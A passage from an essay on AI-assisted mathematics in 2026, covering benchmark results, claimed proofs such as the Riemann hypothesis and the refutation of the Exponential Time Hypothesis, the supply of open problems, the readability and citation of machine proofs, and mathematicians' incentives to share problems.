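The scores may also understate what the models could do. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on a theorem that nobody has formalized. Epoch AI cites one formalization of OpenAI's 18-page unit-distance proof that took 1.2 million lines of code. OpenAI's October release did not have to meet the same budget or format.

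### Epoch AI's graded problems

Epoch AI keeps another list, which is not limited to Erdős problems. It contains research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, graded by how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the grades above "moderately interesting" by who would care. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but probably attract little notice outside the subfield. A "major advance" would lead a typical person working in a broad area, such as number theory, to make time to understand at least the outline. A "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any area and be a candidate for one of the year's best results.

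The first problem AI solved was in the lowest grade, "moderately interesting". Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the two young hobbyists who had worked on Bloom's list, got the solution from GPT‑5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In August The Decoder reported that AI had not yet solved anything in the top two grades.

That record made AI look weaker than it was because of how Epoch AI chose the problems. The list, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced as a pilot, includes only problems whose solutions a computer program can check. A program can test whether a given grid of numbers is a Hadamard matrix, but most open problems ask for a proof that something holds in infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem could not have been on the list. AI helped to solve both by late November, and both were breakthroughs by any reasonable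 reading of Epoch AI's definitions.

The list has also changed. It grew to 50 problems in July, and Epoch AI removed several others, according to the log in its *FrontierMath* (2026). Two of the removed problems already had AI solutions. Epoch AI decided in March that a solution to one would not be publishable in its own right, and in July that the other, the first problem AI had solved, was not notable enough. Both judgments may be right, but it is easier to call a problem minor after AI has solved it. If people keep downgrading problems once they are solved, the count of good problems solved by AI will always look small.

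Credit has been just as hard to assign. In August Epoch AI marked a problem on the symmetries of polynomial equations as solved by humans, although one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September it added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people would probably not have found without AI, and recommended counting these as AI solutions in any two-way comparison between humans and AI.

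### What fell between September and November

The pace after September was much faster than either list had suggested. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Kakaes, in *Transformation*, also reported that a language model had found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, an object mathematicians had long been looking for. It amounts to a consistent way of describing the sphere with complex numbers. Bigger results followed:

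| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI | About 700 manuscripts, including one that rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 |
| October 6 | OpenAI | The Fourier transform needs slightly fewer than n log n steps |
| October 26 | OpenAI, with a separate proof from Anthropic | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false |
| Early November | Physical Superintelligence, a startup | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing is true |
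| November 20 | Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude | The Riemann hypothesis is true |
| November 24 | OpenAI | In a standard model, the Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) operations |

By October 18, OpenAI's catalog of its October release contained 719 manuscripts, three fewer than in the first edition, grouped into 372 families of results, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026). One family can contain several papers on the same problem, so 372 is the better measure of OpenAI's coverage. OpenAI considered about 234 of those problems fully solved. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) lists theoretical computer science, combinatorics and probability among the areas. Estimates of the share of results with formal proofs range from about a third, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), to the 42% that Leech and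 colleagues reported.

The result about the zeta function impressed Tao most. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros that matter for the primes have real parts between 0 and 1, but they could not rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model showed that the zeta function and a family of related functions have no zeros with real parts greater than 7/8. Tao called this the biggest advance on the Riemann hypothesis in five decades.

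The October result limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at most about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would give x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, these bounds are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in phone calls, medical scans and much else. For a signal of n numbers, the usual fast method takes about n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes OpenAI's algorithms of October 6, which take slightly fewer steps and also speed up the multiplication of very large whole numbers. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps, in a standard model of computation, is about n times the square root of log n. For a million numbers, log n (to base two) is about 20 and its square root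 is about 4.5. The actual saving depends on constants that such theorems leave out.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a whole list of conditions, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods need fewer, but under the hypothesis the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. The exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly. As an invented example, if it grew like the square root of n, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of a number with thousands of digits.

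Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16 without human input. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. P versus NP, the more famous question about such puzzles, is still open, because an algorithm whose running time has an exponent like √n is still too slow to count as efficient for that question.

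In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On November 20, Alpöge posted a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. His code also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about related functions.

Volunteers spent the next day checking the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers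 have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean.

The proof took much more human effort than most of the October results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes Kakaes' comparison: Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months, while OpenAI's model produced most of the October results from a single prompt each. So AI evidently solved several hundred lesser problems without a specialist's help, but still needed it in November for the best-known problem in mathematics.

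### Two flows

Fast solving empties a field only if the solutions suggest too few new problems. How few is too few depends on the pace of solving and on how many good problems come from elsewhere. Take an invented field with 200 good open problems. People and machines together solve 100 of them a year. Mathematicians find 20 new ones a year from sources unrelated to recent solutions, such as questions from physicists. Each solution also suggests r new good problems on average. Each year the stock changes by

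```
20 + 100r − 100
```

| New problems per solution (r) | Change per year | What happens to the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +10 | The stock grows |
| 0.8 | 0 | The stock stays the same |
| 0.5 | −30 | It runs out in just under seven years |
| 0.2 | −60 | It runs out in a little over three years |

If the field solves 200 problems a year instead, the break-even value of r rises from 0.8 to 0.9. So the faster the field solves problems, the more it depends on its solutions to generate new questions. Calegari in effect believes that r is high, at least in number theory.

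The calculation leaves out how long a new question stays open. Suppose r is 0.9, which looks safe, but AI solves half of the new questions within weeks and those solutions lead to nothing further. People never learn from that half, so r is effectively 0.45. The stock then falls by 35 a year and runs out in under six years.

### What the solutions left behind

A disproof often leaves a better question than the one it answers. Before May, most experts thought they knew roughly how many unit distances n points can have. Now they know only that the exponent of n is between 1.014 and 4/3, and finding it is a substantial problem. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says, roughly, that any set of numbers must have very many different pairwise sums or pairwise products. The version for whole numbers,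 which is one of Bloom's 68, is still open.

Erdős problem 1 is a good example from the benchmark. Erdős traced it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two selections from the set have the same total. Powers of two meet this condition. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 possible selections, counting the empty one, and each has a different total. But {3, 5, 6, 7} also meets it, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

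Astra disproved this. With large enough sets, its construction gets below any given fraction, but it doesn't indicate how large the sets must be. Bloom thinks a little more work could fix that. He also found a more natural way to understand the argument, in terms of lattices. Earlier work showed that the largest number cannot be much below 2ⁿ/√n. An obvious next question is how close one can get to that limit, and a person could plausibly make progress on it.

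Astra's disproof of problem 74 also raises a new question. The problem is about infinite networks that are almost two-colorable, meaning that any piece with n points can be two-colored after removing at most f(n) links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colors are always enough. Mathematicians can now ask how fast f(n) must grow before a network can need more than three.

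Other new questions were answered quickly. OpenAI's October 6 result on the zeta function raised the question of whether 7/8 could be pushed closer to 1/2. People could have spent careers on that, but Alpöge's proof answered it 45 days later. The Fourier-transform result of the same date raised the question of how much faster an algorithm could be, and OpenAI answered it in 49 days. In both cases, a machine's solution led to a good question, as Calegari would predict, but another AI-assisted proof settled it before most mathematicians could have read the first one.

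The two most famous results of the autumn probably had opposite effects on the supply of problems. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then no fast algorithm exists for this problem." These theorems no longer show anything about those problems, so researchers have to ask again how hard each one is. Some answers follow immediately, because a faster method for 3-SAT also gives a faster method for other classic problems that can be translated into 3-SAT. The rest could occupy researchers for a long time, unless AI finds them first.

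Number theorists, by contrast, had many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. Those theorems are now proved outright, and anyone who was trying to prove one of them without the assumption has lost a project. Torres also notes that Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed with Scientific American what the new ideas might make possible in number theory. If mathematicians can extract usable methods from the proof's 17 million lines of code, the proof may eventually create more problems than it closed.

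### Where people already report a shortage

The most direct evidence of scarcity comes from Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, who writes that it has become "very difficult, and probably impossible," to find suitable problems for doctoral students and other young mathematicians, because next month's model may do in minutes what takes a student four years. Really deep problems remain, but she expects them to take decades. That leaves few, if any, problems that are hard enough to teach a student something but can be finished before the funding ends.

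A field can therefore have plenty of open problems and still be short of good ones for most of its members. P versus NP and the 51 problems remaining on Bloom's list in late October don't rule out such a shortage, since few advisers would give a beginner a problem that both Erdős and OpenAI had failed to solve.

Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries because "there is no point anymore" now that AI has begun solving them. Hundreds of Erdős problems were still open at the time, which suggests that a problem can lose its appeal merely because a machine might solve it at any moment.

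Goldberg calls the present period a "mop-up". She thinks AI is solving the problems that someone could solve if they had read everything ever published, which no human can do. Once these are solved, she expects further progress to depend on new human ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in August about an "overhang" of proofs that existing models could have found sooner if anyone had asked them to.

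On this view, the high rate of solving is temporary. In the hypothetical field above, solutions would fall from 100 a year to perhaps 20 once the backlog was gone, and the stock of open problems would stop shrinking even if r were zero. But Goldberg expects clearing the backlog to take about 20 years, long enough to discourage a generation of students. The theory also assumes that the models do not go beyond existing techniques. One specialist cited by Torres says Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is roughly what the theory predicts. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to tell whether it also contains something new.

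### Why the figures are weak

Tao himself complained about the evidence in his July lecture at the mathematicians' congress, which *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes: "successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) likewise treats the headline results as an existence proof, which shows that AI can solve important problems but not how often it does. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems tried by October is a rare count of attempts, but it does not show how many of those problems were good.

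Company announcements also leave out a growing share of the mathematics done with AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026), the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of those papers must include solutions to good problems that nobody had put on a list.

The lists favor short questions that make sense on their own. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark includes only problems that can be stated in Lean with existing definitions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that Erdős problems are mostly individual problems whose solution need not have broader implications. Much of mathematics works differently. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Daniel Litt as saying that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them." The questions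 that come up in such work rarely reach a public list, so AI may be using up the listed problems much faster than those in mathematics as a whole. It is equally possible that unlisted problems are disappearing just as quickly, as mathematicians ask chatbots about them in private.

On June 27, Epoch AI also stopped displaying unsuccessful AI attempts on its graded problems, although its pages still report solutions and notable partial progress. A mathematician looking for a safe problem would have found the failures at least as useful as the successes.

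### A count that would decide it

To find out whether Tao is right, someone would have to count new good problems as carefully as Epoch AI counts solutions. Panels of mathematicians in several fields could list the problems they consider worth years of work and mark those they would give to a student. The same panels would make a new list every year and record which recent solution, if any, had suggested each new problem. They would also record who or what had solved each solved problem and how long it had been on the list.

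After a few years this would give separate estimates of r for AI solutions and for human solutions of similar difficulty. If AI solved 40 of the listed problems in a year and the panel traced 12 new problems to those solutions, r for AI would be 0.3. If people solved 10 and the panel traced 9 new problems to their solutions, r for humans would be 0.9. Figures like these would support Tao, while a high r for AI, with new problems that last for years, would support Calegari. The student problems would need to be counted separately because they could run out first.

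Different panels would disagree about what counts as good, but that matters less if the same people judge every year. Bloom could start without waiting for anyone else. He chose his 68 problems in August 2026 and could choose again in August 2027, including questions asked since then.

The companies would have to report their failed attempts, so that the panel could tell whether a problem was still unsolved because it was hard or because no model had been used on it. The lists would also have to stay sealed until the year was over. A published list of the best unsolved problems in a field would attract AI searches and distort the count, and mathematicians who feared losing a project would leave their best problems off it.

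## Whether machine solutions bring understanding

Tao's worry matters less if people can learn from a machine's proof what they would have learned by finding a proof themselves. Thomas Bloom judges a proof by whether people learn anything new about the problem from it, which is a stricter standard than correctness. Some of the machine proofs of 2026 easily meet this standard, but people have so far learned almost nothing from others.

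A post in the Lean community's chat archive explains how a correct proof can fail to bring understanding. People who struggle with a problem gain skill and experience, and some of this shows in their paper, for example in the order of the steps or a change from the usual notation. A machine-generated proof can pass every check and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding".

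### The unit-distance proof and its sources

OpenAI's unit-distance proof from May passes Bloom's test, because other mathematicians soon simplified its argument and used related techniques to disprove a second Erdős conjecture. They could not have done either if they had been told only that the unit-distance conjecture was false.

The proof was less clear about where its ideas came from. Melanie Matchett Wood, now a member of AGMAI, told Scientific American that she and her colleagues had recognized "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said the omission would be professional malpractice if a person who knew that literature had made it.

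The complaints grew louder in August, when OpenAI published its ten results. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting used recent ideas without properly citing them. The new limit on sphere packing depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented that argument as its own. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

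The other case was the first non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result until he studied it as he would a colleague's paper. He and others then found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later one, described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. He blamed OpenAI's publicity, in which the company had said nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected that wording. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

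Miller believes the omission was deliberate, which is hard to prove. A language model can reproduce an argument without identifying its source, and the staff who prepared the manuscript may not have recognized it. But they had taken responsibility for the paper, and a specialist in sphere packing would probably have spotted the 2016 argument.

Missing citations are unfair, and they also make a proof harder to learn from. A reader who knows that an argument comes from a 2016 paper can look up what else it has been used for and where it fails. Mathematicians understood the non-sofic group result much better once they had traced where its parts came from, which they had to do themselves.

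A Lean certificate doesn't help readers understand a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI made the August proofs unusually easy to check by including a file that lists twelve main statements and the exact place of each in the code. Anyone who doubted the translation into Lean could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had reviewed the translation and human peer review had yet to begin.

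### Errors and bad writing in the October release

OpenAI's October 6 release was far larger and had mistakes as well as missing citations. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three were withdrawn because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny and that revising research manuscripts was an iterative process.

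Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. This figure is a minimum because it covers only the first few days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a handful of the papers. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups this autumn.

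Lean would have caught the sign error, but most of the release had no Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, explains that OpenAI got its figure of 42% by comparing 300 formalized main results with 719 manuscripts. The formalized results include several of the most important ones, such as the theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of that theorem is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. When they wrote, on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems.

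The writing drew more criticism than the errors. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Huiberts (2026) writes that anyone who proves a theorem also has to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and improve on earlier explanations if they were poor. She argues that OpenAI did neither. It left out attributions, promised code but did not include it, and spread 372 results over 719 files, a practice that academics call salami-slicing. She finds the proofs "fiendishly hard to parse" and thinks any journal would reject them.

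Huiberts also thinks the release did harm. Some ChatGPT users had already found a few of the same results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first. She expects that experts, with or without AI, would soon have found similar results and taken responsibility for explaining them. This objection is strong for the lesser results but weaker for the famous ones, because experts had already spent decades on some of them.

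One of these was the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than standard methods give is as hard as finding the exact one. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked toward a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. She asked GPT‑6 Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

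Yet Moshkovitz also saw something new in it. Proofs in this area depend on codes, ways of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect cheating. The model had invented a bizarre recursive code unlike the ones specialists use. She thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", but suspected that a more natural code might give another proof. The theorem had a Lean certificate, so she could be confident on the first evening that it was true, but understanding it was going to take much longer.

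Tristan Buckmaster had the same experience in August with his own result. He called the first AI-written proof that Levent Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. After Lean verified it on August 22, the two worked around the clock to make it readable. Buckmaster had more reason to understand the proof than almost anyone, but 16 days was not enough. They published at that point anyway because of the dispute with OpenAI, and Buckmaster described the Euler paper as "AI slop".

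### Cohn and the debt that proofs leave behind

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for hastily written code that works. Writing it this way saves the author time at first but slows down everyone who later has to change the code. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, applies the idea to proofs that nobody has explained.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, begins by claiming that answers without understanding are of limited use even to people who only want answers. Someone outside mathematics seldom asks the question whose answer would help them most, so a mathematician who replies with only a result usually doesn't give them what they need. Both the person asking and the mathematician have to understand enough to correct the question.

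He then argues that nobody can acquire understanding passively. People have to question and reconstruct ideas, which is why students do problem sets and write dissertations. A discovery therefore remains "just words on a page" until other mathematicians have worked through it, which takes far more effort in total than writing it down. As a cautionary example from human mathematics, Cohn cites Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Mathematicians as a community have not managed to understand the work. Even if the proof is right, Cohn writes, it has not had the impact one would hope for.

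Cohn's happier example is Maryna Viazovska, who won the Fields Medal for solving a problem he had worked on for many years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up new work he could contribute to. He argues that AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating solutions, and that they often produce "math slop". It may be correct and may even contain important new ideas, but it is miserable to read. People also produce slop at an early stage, but then try hard to clean it up.

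The October release shows how such a debt can grow. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. Suppose each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The main result then has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of being secure. For a further paper that relied on it and was equally likely to be sound, the chance would be about 81%. The sign error spread from one paper to two more through this kind of dependence.

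Mathematicians are better off than programmers in one respect, because a theorem that relies on an earlier one needs only the earlier theorem's statement to be true. Someone can therefore replace an ugly proof with a clear one without affecting later results. If Lean has certified the theorem, the risk calculated above also disappears. Mathematicians still need to understand the proof, and they can postpone that work without invalidating later results. But the longer they postpone it, the more results they will have that they can cite but don't understand well enough to adapt.

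### What people did with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best evidence that people can quickly close such a gap in understanding comes from computer science. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within two days of OpenAI announcing its refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up the best bounds for simplicity. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's version instead of OpenAI's.

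The idea they had to extract is a saving that repeats. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes it for Anthropic's version, which works on a network of nodes joined by edges that carry bits. At each level of the procedure, the number of nodes is the square of the number before, while the cost per bit, which sits in the exponent of the running time, falls by a constant factor. To produce the final bound, that factor has to be about 0.71, or 1/√2. Starting from two nodes, the numbers are:

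| Level | Nodes | Cost per bit, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.25 |

With N nodes, the cost has fallen by a factor of √(log N), taking logarithms to base two. For 65,536 nodes the logarithm is 16, and its square root is 4. The saving grows very slowly, but it never stops growing, and the hypothesis said that there was a limit. The full running time for n variables is

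```
2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))
```

The extra factor, log log n, cancels the gain at first. For n = 65,536 it equals 4, which uses up the whole saving.

Once people understood the recursion, they could use it for other things. *Lowered crossover points* shows that if the tables in the algorithm hold whole numbers, the same procedure counts the settings of the variables that satisfy exactly j of the conditions, for every j. This refutes a second conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis. An older theorem linked the two conjectures, so this refutation could already have been derived, but neither company's paper had mentioned it. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) builds on OpenAI's theorem to solve a different problem faster, that of picking items so that each given set contains exactly one of them.

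To repair the many theorems that had assumed the hypothesis, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, replaced it with a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. They proved that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. The usual way of proving that a problem is hard therefore still works, with slightly weaker conclusions.

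A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that needs no outside results. In a statement about AI, which Cook (2026) reprints in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they said they had used Astra extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. Astra thus helped them understand what another model had found, much as it had helped Moshkovitz.

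Szeider checked the Lean statement and found it correct, for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every combination for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Nobody will ever run these algorithms, so the refutation is valuable almost entirely for what people learn from it, and they learned a good deal within a month.

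### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009. The conjecture concerns polynomials in n variables whose value lies between 0 and 1 whenever every variable is 0 or 1. It says that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies substantially from one random input to another, then at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. The requirement that the value vary substantially excludes polynomials such as the average of a million bits, where no single bit matters much but the value on random inputs is nearly always close to 1/2.

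Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains the link to quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by repeatedly finding and reading the most influential bit until no influential bit is left. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the computer can determine the answer. The new proof guarantees an influence of about 1/d⁶, which keeps the number of steps manageable. Quantum computers therefore have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

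An internal Claude model running in the startup's own software produced the proof, which has a Lean certificate. Human experts have also gone through and understood it. Within days of the announcement, readers could turn to an exposition by four specialists, Guy Blanc at MIT and three people at Stanford: Li-Yang Tan, Carmen Strassle and Jordan Docter. Aaronson recommended it as a starting point, though he had not yet understood the proof himself.

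Two things made this easier than reading the October papers. Some specialists had built research programs around the conjecture and had proved special cases as recently as August, so they were ready to read the proof. The startup also waited to announce the result, which Aaronson had known about for several weeks and had to keep secret. The drawback was that anyone else working on the conjecture in those weeks was wasting time.

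### Whether to blame the machines, the haste or the lack of readers

Every famous result from this period has some kind of Lean proof, so Lean cannot explain why people have understood some of them and not others:

| Result | Lean proof | What people had made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Yes, assuming two older theorems | Simplified it and reused the method |
| Euler equations with a smooth force, August | Yes | Its own authors called the write-up slop |
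| Unique Games, October | Yes | On the first evening, an expert could not read it without AI |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Yes, for a slightly weaker bound | Two simpler proofs in two days, another in a month |
| Aaronson–Ambainis, November | Yes | A full exposition by four specialists |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Yes, 17.4 million lines | A certificate that it is correct, and little understanding yet |

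Part of the problem is how the models write. Buckmaster and Moshkovitz both found the model-written text they read dreadful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of its Lean code, which would take about 20 months to read at one line per second, eight hours a day. The remedy is to train models to explain as well as to prove. Training them to explain is harder, because no program can yet reliably reward clarity the way a proof checker can reward correctness. But Astra was already able to help two sets of experts with hard proofs, so a company could at least have a model rewrite each paper before publishing it.

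Haste explains the missing citations and the sign error better than it explains the unreadable proofs. With a few more weeks, specialists could have pointed out the 2016 argument on sphere packing before publication instead of after. The wait for Lean proofs is also getting shorter. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September and that the company could do the same work in 30 hours by November. OpenAI published before finishing its formalizations and promised to add more as it obtained them. But AGMAI had asked for significant results as soon as possible. A short delay with a fixed end date, and an immediate notice of which problems are affected, would largely address both concerns.

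The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that the lack of readers matters most. Machines found the refutation and two companies published it in quick succession, yet established researchers simplified it within two days. They had secure jobs, and the result affected everyone in their field. Few of the October papers have such an audience. OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If four specialists spent a month on each of the 372 families of results, explaining them all would take 124 person-years. Aaronson, who welcomed the proof of his own conjecture, wondered "when if ever we'll have time to digest it all."

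OpenAI has promised money for workshops, which would help with the major results. The other results need people who can spend months on one paper, and mathematics departments have few jobs for that. Moshkovitz's hunch that the Unique Games theorem has a more natural proof is the kind of idea a human project would have pursued. Anyone who follows it up now will be looking for a second proof, which usually earns less credit than the first.

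## Whether mathematicians will keep sharing problems, and what might help

As long as the first proof earns most of the credit, a mathematician with a promising problem has to think about who else will hear of it. Suppose she values being first at 10 points. Working alone, she has a 30% chance of solving the problem. If she announces it in a talk, other people's suggestions raise her chance to 50%, but somebody else may finish before her. Call the chance of that q if she announces the problem and s if she keeps quiet. Her two choices are then worth:

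```
announcing:      10 × 0.5 × (1 − q)
keeping quiet:   10 × 0.3 × (1 − s)
```

| Who might finish first | q | s | Announcing | Keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only other people | 10% | 0% | 4.5 | 3 |
| A company that searches whatever it hears about | 60% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| A company that would have tried the problem anyway | 60% | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |

In this invented example, announcing becomes the worse choice once q passes 40%, if silence is completely safe. The work of turning an idea into a proof used to keep q low, but AI removes much of that work. In *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern University suspects that mathematicians could risk being open partly because a proof took enormous effort even with a full outline.

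In the last row, she gains nothing by staying silent. A company that works through every problem on a public list will reach hers whether or not she mentions it, so she may as well ask for help. Secrecy is most useful for a question she has just thought of, or for a half-finished approach to a famous problem. Navier–Stokes, for example, had been on the Millennium list for 26 years when a rumor about somebody's progress set off OpenAI's search. If mathematicians do become secretive, the public lists will probably look the same, but mathematicians will share less in conversations and early drafts, where the loss is hard to see.

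An exchange on Thomas Bloom's website shows what mathematicians would lose if they stopped sharing problems. In November 2025 van Doorn posted partial progress, made without AI, on a 1981 Erdős problem about square-free integers, which have no repeated prime factor. According to Quanta Magazine, Terence Tao replied later that day that the argument had a flaw, and the two discussed it until van Doorn convinced him. By posting a comment, van Doorn had got a careful check from a Fields medalist. A year later, anyone who read such a comment could have given it to an AI model and asked it to finish the problem.

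### What people report

Auffinger gave the most direct account of changed behavior on September 22, two weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Colleagues had told him they would no longer post on arXiv, where mathematicians share papers before publication. He had also seen trainees post rushed papers because they feared others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He counted himself as part of the problem because he now advises his students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress.

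Hiding and rushing both make sense, depending on whether an idea is already public. Mathematicians can protect a private idea by saying nothing, but once their strategy is in print, they can only try to be quick.

In an October 15 interview reported by EconoTimes, Tao said that OpenAI's October release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects, and that mathematicians working on overlapping problems had received no advance notice. He explained that students and postdocs use moderately hard problems to build expertise and show what they can do. He feared that mathematicians might stop sharing their questions if an AI system could answer them first. Bumiller's New York Times article *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’* (2026) also describes mathematicians who were close to solving problems after years of work and "found themselves beaten in an instant".

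All of this is testimony, and Auffinger gives no names or numbers. In his remark about secrecy, Tao worries about what people may do. Nobody appears to have surveyed mathematicians on whether they are holding back ideas, and there is no well-documented case of anyone withdrawing a problem list or canceling a talk. A survey would not be hard to run, since AGMAI got more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians about OpenAI's unpublished results.

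The documented secrecy is mostly by companies. OpenAI waited two weeks before its October release, and Physical Superintelligence held back its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for weeks. Both companies were holding back answers, whereas Tao fears that mathematicians will hide questions.

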